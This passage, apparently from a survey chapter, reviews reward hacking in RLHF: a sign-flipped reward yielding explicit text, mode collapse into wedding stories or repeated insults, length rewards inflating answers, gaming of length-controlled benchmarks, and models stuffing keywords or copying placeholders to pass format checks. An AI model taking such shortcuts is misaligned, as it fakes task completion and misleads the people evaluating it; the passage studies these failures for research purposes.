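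Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reproduction of the style experiments. Its learning curves are nearly identical to those from OpenAI's original code, even though the team had to replace part of the original book data, which had been lost or corrupted, with similar data. Learning curves track the score during training, so the match supports the optimisation results but doesn't test the 77% figure.

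### The run with the reversed sign

In one of the human-feedback runs, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, the model was trained to get the lowest human ratings while staying close to natural language. By the optimum formula, the policy was moving towards the reference model reweighted by exp(−r/β).

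Pushed towards the opposite of "positive and happy", the model wrote sexually explicit text rather than the sad or angry text one would expect, and soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or offensive continuations as "strongly negative" and never to choose them, even if their attitude was positive. The reward model learned this rule along with the labellers' views on mood, so it gave explicit text its lowest scores.

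The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the result as "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. It suggests giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line.

In *IDRF*, Gromadskii, Li and colleagues (2026) later trained a model to write text that a review classifier would assign one star. With no penalty for drifting, it wrote long complaints about "junk" and "garbage" that deserved "0 stars". A review classifier gives its lowest score to an angry customer's complaint, whereas the human-trained reward model gave its lowest to what the instructions had forbidden.

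The labels therefore combined at least two judgements in one number: how happy a text was and whether it was acceptable. This would have been hard to see in the normal run, because the highest-scoring text is both cheerful and inoffensive. An Amazon classifier was not trained to make the second judgement. The researchers had written it into the labellers' instructions, so it didn't necessarily reflect the labellers' own views. A person judging a whole novel might accept an explicit scene in one book and object to it in another, but the labels reflected a blanket rule. This part of the human signal was closer to a keyword filter than to a reader's overall judgement.

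### Every story ends at a wedding

Another OpenAI model, a GPT model that the team had accidentally trained too hard on a positive-sentiment reward, reportedly ended every story at a wedding party, whatever the opening. The team had apparently tried only openings from fiction. The transition was usually smooth and made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 paper, described the model to another researcher, who posted the account from memory on an online forum. The evidence is anecdotal, since the post included no samples or measurements.

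In the same forum discussion, Christiano offered an explanation. The sentiment model was a weak predictor and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation no matter how the story began. He contrasted this with a model trained to do what users ask, where the reward depends on how well a response addresses the request, so different prompts have different best responses.

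The KL penalty may explain the smooth transitions, since it discourages text that would be very improbable after the opening. It does much less to prevent the wedding. Suppose training makes a turn towards a wedding 1,000 times as probable as before. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69. On the log-odds scale, the reward rises by the same amount when the classifier's rating goes from 50% positive to two-thirds positive. The reward for a wedding rated 99% positive easily outweighs the penalty.

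Each wedding story might also be fluent, cheerful and reasonably connected to its opening, so it could pass many quality checks, and a person who read only that one might well prefer it to the untuned model's version. A reader would notice the fault only after several stories. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that measures applied to one output at a time can't detect mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a small range of high-scoring outputs. It argues that detecting the collapse requires measures of a whole set of outputs, such as their diversity, which the usual training measurements leave out.

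### Measuring the loss of variety

Removing the KL penalty also reduced variety in the film-review study by Ramamurthy and colleagues. Gromadskii and colleagues measured a more severe loss of variety in October 2026. They used a masked diffusion model, which starts with every position in the text hidden and fills in several at a time instead of writing from left to right. After training it on Amazon fashion reviews, they rewarded it with log p, which can't rise above zero, where p is the classifier's probability that the review has one star. They trained one version with no restraint and another with their own substitute for the KL penalty, because the penalty itself is too hard to compute directly for this kind of model.

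| Source of the reviews | Average reward | Reviews that end | Token variety | Perplexity | Distance from real one-star reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real one-star reviews | −0.950 | 100% | 0.95 | 53 | 0.03 |
| Model before reward training | −5.070 | 100% | 0.96 | 92 | 2.5 |
| Reward only | −0.008 | 9% | 0.72 | 77 | 28.8 |
| Reward with restraint | −0.044 | 100% | 0.90 | 65 | 10.9 |

Token variety is 1 when no token repeats within a review. The last column measures how far a whole set of reviews is from a set of real one-star reviews.

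With the reward alone, 906 of 1,000 samples ran to the 127-token limit without ending. The classifier's score did not reward the policy for stopping, and a longer review has room for more insults. Perplexity did not reveal the problem. Lower perplexity normally suggests more natural text, but here it fell from 92 to 77 because a model can easily predict the word "junk" after it has already appeared several times.

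Real one-star reviews score well below both tuned models, with an average reward of −0.95. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 39%, compared with 99% for the repetitive text. A customer with a broken zip may still mention the nice colour or quick delivery, and the classifier treats such remarks as evidence of a higher rating. The policy earned its reward by leaving out these mixed feelings.

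The restraint fixed the endings and most of the repetition, but the reviews written with it are still much further from real one-star reviews than the output of the model before reward training. The distances are 10.9 and 2.5, even though the earlier model was not aimed at one-star reviews. The test covered a single product category, and the distance measure is not a human judgement, but the result suggests that fluent, complete reviews can still exaggerate what customers write.

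An experimenter can also add variety to the reward. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) describes a model that continues film reviews for 32 tokens, with a prompt that says whether the review should be positive or negative. Its reward is

R = P(requested sentiment) + (number of different words / total number of words)

Training raised the share of continuations with the requested sentiment from 60% to 99%, and the average reward from 1.52 to 1.99 out of 2. Since the sentiment term can't exceed 1, the word term must have averaged at least 0.987. At 32 tokens each, the continuations therefore averaged fewer than one repeated word for every two continuations. Ordinary prose often repeats "the", "a" and "and", so this level of variety is probably unnatural too.

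The added term only penalises repetition within a single text. It would penalise a review that used "great" ten times, but not a policy that answered every positive prompt with the same sentence of 20 different words. It would barely lower the reward for the wedding stories.

### What changes inside the model

Two studies looked inside small models to find out what training on a sentiment score had changed. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (Anand and Getzen, 2024) applied PPO to a GPT-2 already fine-tuned on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. On new prompts, the average sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

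Anand and Getzen found that PPO barely changed the model's parameters. They compared the parameters before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, and nearly all the values were at least 0.9998. To find parts of the network that promote negative words, they trained a simple classifier to separate positive from negative reviews using the network's internal activity. They then searched for "value vectors" that pointed in the negative direction. Value vectors are the components that each layer adds to the network's internal activity. One of the vectors they found promoted "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless". PPO left this vector and the other negative ones almost unchanged.

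The model therefore kept its means of producing negative text but used them less. To test this, Anand and Getzen multiplied the activity feeding the most negative vectors by 10. The average sentiment fell from 0.80 to 0.43, reversing much of the training's effect but remaining above the original 0.27. Scaling an equal number of arbitrary vectors would be a useful control, since any large disturbance might pull an extreme score back towards the middle. Some of the negative vectors were also more active after PPO than before, which complicates the explanation.

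They also added a reward term for changing the negative vectors themselves. When this term was too strong, the model stopped producing normal language, and they found no stable setting that removed the negative content and kept the text intact. For ordinary use, it may be just as well that the content survived, because a model needs some representation of "mediocre" to write an honest review of a mediocre film.

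Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used an even simpler reward and asked how accurately a model had learned it. VADER is a list of words with sentiment ratings from −4 to +4, each averaged over ten people. The reward added up the ratings of all the words in a text, V(word), and divided by 5:

r = (1/5) · Σ V(word), limited to between −10 and +10

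Marks and colleagues added the limits because training collapsed without them. People rated individual words rather than whole texts. "Great" has a rating of 3.1, so writing it 17 times earns the maximum reward. "Not great" earns as much as "great" unless the list has an entry for "not". In practice, with a fairly strong KL penalty, the tuned models averaged rewards between 1.4 and 2.1. A reward of 2 means a total rating of 10, or about three more strongly positive words than strongly negative ones.

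Marks and colleagues then tried to recover the word ratings from the models' internal activity. They compared the activity for sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate how strongly a word would have been rewarded. They measured how well the probe's estimates matched VADER's ratings by rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

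| Model | Rank correlation with VADER | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76% | 84% |

The Pythia-160m correlation of 0.093 is very weak, though probably not due to chance. Marks and colleagues describe it as high. The probes usually identified whether a word's sentiment was positive or negative, but recovered almost nothing about how strong it was. They were more accurate for words that the tuned model generated often, and so had received more feedback on.

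It is less clear how much of this the models learned from the reward. A language model already distinguishes "great" from "awful" before any reinforcement learning, so the correct signs could come from its original training. The study's baseline, an untrained probe, doesn't rule this out. The correlations may also be weak because the probe had to estimate exact word values from only five layers. In a separate test, Marks and colleagues switched off internal features that GPT-4 had identified as relevant to the task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, fell slightly in Pythia-70m and didn't change in GPT-Neo.

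One of the mismatches was the word "precious". VADER scores it +2.7, but the probe for GPT-Neo estimated −0.81, which counts as an error when measured against the reward. But film critics often use "precious" to mean affected or too pleased with itself, and a person reading the whole review would know which meaning was intended. One word isn't enough to tell whether the model had picked up the critics' usage or the probe was wrong, but the VADER reward adds 2.7 to the total either way.

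## Length and word counts as the reward

A length reward does not depend on what a text says, so a nonsensical response can still earn full marks. Even so, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that judges preferred the answers a model gave after tuning on such a reward to those it gave before. They did so about as often as after ordinary RLHF with a learned reward model.

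Researchers already knew that RLHF makes responses longer but had mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the apparent improvement came from the extra length.

### Three datasets and one formula

The policies all started from Llama-7B, an early 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preference data:

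- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons, made by people, of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies from conversations with an assistant. A language model wrote both replies, and the worse one came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". No person chose between them.

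For each dataset they trained a reward model and then ran PPO against it, with a KL coefficient of 0.04. In a second run, they replaced the reward model with

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where length is the number of tokens in the response and L is a target. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, in each case well above the starting model's average.

With L at 156, an empty response scores 0, one of 100 tokens scores 0.64, and one of 156 tokens scores 1. A response of 230 tokens, the average that ordinary PPO reached on WebGPT, scores 0.53, about the same as one of 82 tokens. In the WebGPT runs, generation stopped at 156 tokens during training, so responses could not exceed the target and longer ones always scored higher.

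Singhal and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's 12 simulated labellers instead of people to compare each policy's responses with the starting model's on 500 new prompts per dataset. They also tested length-only PPO without the KL penalty, and a baseline with no training that uses the longest of eight responses from the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT: tokens | WebGPT: win rate | Stack: tokens | Stack: win rate | RLCD: tokens | RLCD: win rate |
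|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 50% | 203 | 50% | 59 | 50% |
| PPO, learned reward model | 230 | 58% | 257 | 58% | 94 | 63% |
| PPO, length reward | 118 | 56% | 252 | 59% | 98 | 64% |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 167 | 53% | 248 | 58% | 163 | 51% |
| Longest of eight, no training | 141 | 48% | 249 | 57% | 117 | 52% |

With 500 prompts, the sampling error on a win rate is about ±4 percentage points, so the win rates of the length reward and the learned reward models are indistinguishable on all three datasets. For WebGPT, training a reward model on 19,600 human comparisons gave no measurable advantage over a simple length formula.

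### More than length changed

If the judges simply liked long answers, choosing the longest of eight should also have done well. It did on Stack, where every method produced about 250 tokens and won between 57% and 59% of comparisons, so length alone could explain the result there.

On the other two datasets, picking the longest of eight responses won less often than training on length. For WebGPT questions, the longest-of-eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-trained policy's responses averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the win rates were 52% for longest-of-eight and 64% for the length-trained policy. The length-trained policy wrote shorter responses on both datasets, so training on length had improved something other than length.

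Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is why rewarding length alone can improve responses. The easiest way to write more is to repeat oneself, but the penalty discourages this, so the policy has to add text the reference model might plausibly have written, such as a second reason or an example. Consistent with this explanation, runs without the penalty produced longer responses, but their win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

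The penalty can't be the whole explanation, though. At the optimum, responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so a 120-token answer should be no better than the 120-token answers that model already gave. The same is true of answers chosen as the longest of eight samples. If the length-trained policy wrote better answers at a given length, the improvement must have come from the way PPO approaches the optimum. PPO may have concentrated probability on the responses the model was already most likely to give, removing some of the erratic ones that random sampling produces, but the experiment didn't test this.

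### How much of the learned reward was length

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the rise in the learned reward in ordinary PPO runs came from longer responses. They sorted responses by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of responses in each bucket, is the *non-length reward gain*.

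Suppose short answers always earn 0 and long answers earn 1. A model that goes from 10% long answers to 90% raises its average reward from 0.1 to 0.9. The non-length reward gain is zero, because neither the short answers nor the long ones got better.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise | 2% | 53% | 27% |

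Stack's share is probably higher because its answers were already close to the token limit and could not grow much. On WebGPT and Stack, few responses from before and after PPO fell into the same buckets, so the comparison is less reliable. When Singhal and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%.

The measure also attributes to length the effect of anything that comes with a longer answer. If an answer gets a higher reward because it includes a relevant fact that takes 25 more tokens to state, the gain is counted as an effect of length. The 2% therefore doesn't mean that 98% of the improvement came from padding.

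The printed examples from ordinary PPO include both padding and real improvement. Before PPO, the model answered a question about why adults don't roll out of bed with one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it gave seven sentences with about six times as many words, including the claim that muscle control helps adults "remain upright while sleeping". When asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a paragraph about the other options.

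### Balancing the data by length

The reward models learned their preference for length from data in which that preference was fairly weak. In the WebGPT comparisons, always picking the longer answer matches the human choice 55.7% of the time, and the reward model trained on those comparisons matched it 61.5% of the time. Yet when that model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with the answers' lengths at 0.72 on average.

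Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training to see how this happened. On most pairs, the reward model never became confident either way. When it was confident, it mostly preferred the longer answer, and its confident errors were mostly longer answers that people had rejected. Length seems to have been the one pattern that was easy to learn from noisy choices, and the model applied it far more consistently than people did.

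To remove the pattern, they balanced the data. For each difference in length, such as 20 tokens, they discarded pairs until the preferred answer was the longer one in half of those that remained. They then trained new reward models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement if one always picks the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward-model accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
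| Reward-model accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of score with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Part of the fall may come from having less data. The test pairs also presumably still favoured longer answers, and a model without the length rule could no longer benefit from that. Still, the original model had apparently learned little from people's choices besides length.

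Something other than length must have decided many of the human comparisons, because the longer answer lost in 44% of them. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on fewer than 20,000 noisy examples failed to learn what that was, and a 13-billion-parameter one was only slightly more accurate.

The Stack result is more encouraging. A policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and the judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation with length, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

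Changes to PPO itself also gave mixed results. On WebGPT, rescaling the reward kept responses to 128 tokens on average, compared with 230 for ordinary PPO. Judges preferred the shorter responses 49% of the time, so the additional 100 tokens made no measurable difference. With the same change, the win rate was lower on Stack (46%) and RLCD (41%). Subtracting a length penalty often stopped the reward from improving at all.

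A reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness scored longer responses slightly lower, with a correlation of about −0.3. Refusals are short and usually harmless. PPO against this reward model didn't lengthen the responses, but they eventually began to look strange, so the reward model probably relied on shortcuts other than length.

### Informative answers or biased judges

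The length reward may have succeeded because length is a fair sign of how informative an answer is. An answer that gives three reasons is longer than one that gives a single reason. The starting models were also terse, averaging 59 tokens on RLCD, and many people would have welcomed fuller replies. Alternatively, the simulated judges may have shared the reward models' bias toward length, in which case a policy trained to write more would win whether or not its answers had improved.

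The judges' bias toward length can't alone explain the results. Judges that only counted tokens would have preferred the longest of eight sampled answers to the length-trained policy's answers, and would have rejected the 148-token Stack answers. But a judge can respond to quality and still give too much credit for length.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured that extra credit in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible while including all necessary information, the rate fell to 22.9%. Asking the weaker Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win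 rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that an older GPT-4 got with an ordinary prompt.

They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

P(model's answer wins) = σ( a + φ · tanh(d / s) + c )

Here, a is the difference in quality between the two models, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of d, and c adjusts for how hard the instruction is. Because tanh levels off, going from 100 extra words to 200 matters more than going from 1,000 to 1,100. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, the method sets d to zero and recalculates the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

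With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. Models that wrote short answers rose in the ranking, and open models that had been through RLHF fell the most. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the benchmark's bias.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence that this was more than chance is moderate (p = 0.07). The Arena votes were not corrected for length, so GPT-4 Turbo apparently gave more weight to length than these voters did, though they may still have given it some. The first version of AlpacaEval made no correction because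 Dubois and colleagues had found in earlier work that people's biases on the benchmark's original data were similar to the automatic judge's.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression behind a length-controlled win rate needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate the effect of length. The benchmark doesn't check that it has them. The win rate can also be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only its best answers of about the right length. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the short answers' failures to their length. A safeguard reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

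The correction also departs from how a reader judges an answer, because length is part of what makes the answer good or bad. Someone who asks for a train time and gets four paragraphs has good reason to mark the answer down, but the regression could remove that penalty as an effect of length.

Later work has tried to remove the bias from the reward model itself. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from the length of the response alone. Scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. The researchers then retrained the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions.

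Before retraining, the reward model built on Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, agreed with people on 81% of the pairs in which they chose the longer response, but on only 48% of those in which they chose the shorter one. After retraining, it agreed on 69% and 66%, and its overall accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.3%. Both versions were also used to label data for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B. The corrected version produced a policy whose responses averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. With GPT-4 as the judge and no allowance for length, that policy's win rate was 67% instead of 62%, so the original reward model had been rewarding length that even GPT-4 didn't favor.

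Zhao and colleagues concede that removing all correlation with length may go too far. They write that people often favour more detailed responses, and usually rate a thorough explanation above a vague one in tasks such as summarising. Some users also ask for a long answer. People chose the longer response in 58% of pairs in the test data, and nobody knows how much of that preference reflects useful detail.

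The same uncertainty applies to the length-only runs of 2023. The starting models gave such short answers that some extra length probably helped, but the judges probably also overrated longer answers. Separating the two effects would require human ratings, which Singhal and colleagues did not collect.

### Target lengths for reasoning models

Length rewards are now common in training reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and each one takes time and money to produce, so developers have a practical reason to control length. The reward usually also includes a check that the final answer is correct.

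Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to think for as long as the prompt tells it to. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each of 40,000 mathematics problems, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |target − length|

Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, so a correct answer can miss by up to 3,333 tokens and still outscore a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

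Averaged over a set of mathematics problems, the model's responses came within about 3% of the target length. Individual responses typically missed by around 18%, but long and short misses partly cancel in the average. On general reasoning and knowledge questions, which were not in the training data, the average error was between 20% and 40%. Accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without length targets. This may be partly because an exact target makes the model use as many tokens on an easy problem as on a hard one.

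A second version treats the number as a maximum. A correct answer at the limit gets a reward of 0.5, a shorter correct answer gets more, up to 1, and a wrong answer gets 0. This version matched the accuracy of the model without length targets. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training that commercial model with both rewards, first for about 300 steps on exact targets and then for about 100 on maximum lengths.

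Other recent models are trained with length limits that close a loophole in the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection (November 2026), describes training on web-search questions with known answers. If the model's answer doesn't match the reference exactly, a program checks its length before passing it to a judge. An answer scores zero if it is longer than 150 characters or 4.5 times the length of the reference, whichever is greater. The limit is meant to stop the model from listing several possible answers so that the judge might accept one. For a question with a single short answer, such a limit comes close to what a person would want.

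### When shorter reasoning helps and when it hurts

Some pressure towards shorter reasoning can raise accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with length penalties of various strengths. In many of their tests, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% right with a penalty that kept it to about 6,600 tokens. With no penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens and got 19.5% right.

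They found that longer reasoning had two opposite effects. When they sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was right more often at greater lengths, but more of the individual answers differed from it, and eventually this scatter outweighed the gain. Whether long reasoning is worthwhile therefore depends partly on whether it is practical to sample many answers and use the most common one.

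Penalizing length too heavily can reduce accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trains models to make decisions and penalizes reasoning only beyond a set number of tokens. A threshold of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning but reduced accuracy on pairs of calculation-heavy decisions to 52.9%, compared with 61.7% without a penalty. Without the penalty, however, reasoning was 40% longer than with a threshold of 3,072 tokens, and about a third of it reached the 4,096-token maximum before finishing. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) reports that a length penalty can come to dominate the reward, after which training gradually collapses and accuracy declines.

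If the reward subtracts a length penalty from every response, right or wrong, a model that can't solve a problem gets the highest reward by giving up quickly. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of samples. Suppose it samples four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Correctness is zero for all of them, so their rewards differ only by length, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages are the same however small the penalty is, so weakening it doesn't reduce the pressure to give up on the hardest problems, where every sampled answer may be wrong.

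The usual remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard form as 1 − γ · length for a correct answer, with a small γ, and 0 for a wrong one, so a group of only wrong answers has no effect on the policy. But the paper reports that naively mixing correctness and length rewards often lowers performance. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, to stop the model from earning reward for very short wrong answers. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the length penalty on problems that the model rarely solves, so that it can think longer about them. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes alternating between training phases with and without a token budget, which cut output by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance.

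In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with two deliberately simple rewards. One subtracted the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum allowed, from its correctness score, and the other added it.

With the reward for short responses, Qwen3-4B at first wrote less and stayed about as accurate. Then its responses began to get longer again, although every additional token lowered the reward, and most of the growth was in wrong answers. He et al. suspect that continued pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so that more and more of its responses became incoherent. The reward for long responses did make them longer, but later in training much of the growth coincided with the model repeating steps it had already taken.

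They also found that reasoning length mattered mainly for problems the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The model nearly always got easy problems right and hard ones wrong, whatever the length. Their own method therefore splits the sampled answers to each problem into a shorter half and a longer half, and rewards answers for being shorter or longer depending on which half was more accurate. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points.

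A token count also can't show why a response is short. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from a recommendation model that produces search queries. The model's reasoning may be brief because the user's intention is obvious, or because the model has produced a popular query without using the user's data. An exact length target has a similar weakness, since the model can reach it through repetition.

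A penalty for verbosity sometimes removes words that readers would not miss. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers wanted to limit second thoughts in its ordinary answers. With the penalty, the average response to a mathematics problem contained 0.6 words that signal such rethinking, compared with 7.3 without it. Part of the drop came from shorter responses, but the rate per 1,000 characters also fell, from 0.75 to 0.21.

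Nearly all of these results come from tasks in which a program can check the answer, which limits how much damage a length term can do. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) tested a length penalty on a yes-or-no task about stories, and the penalty made a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate and more concise. The paper predicts that concision and quality will be harder to balance in long-form writing. A story has no final answer to check, and a reader may value passages that a length penalty would remove.

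## Format, keyword and counting checks as the reward

Besides length, users ask for many other properties that a program can measure, such as exactly five bullet points, two mentions of "waterproof" in a product description, or no commas. Such a prompt combines a request for information or a piece of writing with constraints on the form of the answer. A short program can usually check whether a response meets the constraints but rarely whether it fulfills the request, so a reward built from these programs covers only part of the prompt.

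### From instruction to reward

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known collection of such checks. The benchmark has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, chosen because they are easy to check or common in real use. The types include word and paragraph counts, required and forbidden keywords, a response entirely in capitals or in a given language, a title in double angle brackets, and valid JSON.

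Most of the programs are simple. The comma check searches for a comma, the keyword check counts matches, and the JSON check tries to parse the response and records a failure if it can't.

Even these programs' results can differ from a reader's judgement. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text make a plain comparison fail, although no reader would object. They therefore also report a looser score, for which the program tests eight versions of the response, one for each combination of keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. The response passes if any version does. But a response over its word limit may then wrongly pass because the program has removed a line.

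By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. They wrote 58 new ones and attached most of them to real users' chatbot requests to create IFBench, a 300-prompt benchmark. Many of the new constraints are both odd and hard. One requires two statements for every question, another allows only words whose lengths are prime numbers, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

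To turn the checks into a reward, an experimenter can average them. For a prompt with n constraints,

r = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where each v is 1 if the response meets that constraint and 0 if it doesn't. A response that meets three constraints out of four earns 0.75, whichever one it misses. Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum, so that some constraints can count for more. A check that a reasoning model has put its working between the right tags is a reward of the same kind.

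### Better scores and worse answers

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an early, fairly cautious use of these checks. The training data contained about 15,000 prompts with IFEval-style constraints and a similar number of mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 82.4%. Some runs reached 84.8%, but those models tended to do worse on other tests. Runs that drifted further from the reference model also produced over-optimised responses to prompts with constraints.

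Pyatkin and colleagues optimized much harder against this kind of reward. They took the same 8-billion-parameter model after DPO, before any reinforcement learning, and trained it with GRPO on prompts that each carried one or more constraints. The constraints came from IFEval and from 29 new types written for training, none of which appear in IFBench. The last column below shows results for a second version of the reward, which also used a learned reward model.

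| Benchmark | Before | Checks only | Checks and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% | 86.1% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% | 30% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5% | 21.3% | 31.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.3% | 83.2% | – |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.7% | 66.4% | – |

The rise on IFBench is good evidence that the model learned something general, because it had never trained on the benchmark's constraints. It improved most on rules about individual words, such as the prime-number rule, which it followed 48% of the time, up from 7%.

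The fall on AlpacaEval 2 is harder to excuse because that benchmark uses ordinary instructions with no odd constraints added, so the trained model got worse at ordinary requests too. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell by more than a third. The mathematics and knowledge scores changed much less, which suggests that the model kept most of its knowledge but became worse at writing a full answer.

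In one extreme example they print, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more pots a day for every yuan it takes off the price. The task is to find the price cut that gives the highest daily profit. The response must also have at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model responded by repeating those five words in bold, which meets every constraint if it goes on long enough. The reward for this prompt did not depend on the right answer, which is a cut of 19.60 yuan for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan.

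Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, describe four shortcuts of this kind:

- copying a placeholder, such as the word "title" inside double angle brackets, instead of writing a title
- filling a list with dummy entries
- repeating a letter or word to reach a required count
- copying the markers between sections without writing the sections

The test prompts were written to invite these shortcuts and kept out of training so that the policy could not learn to avoid detection. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on code checks alone took a shortcut on up to 66% of them. A KL penalty did not solve the problem, but having a language model judge whether each response fulfilled the user's intent reduced it considerably.

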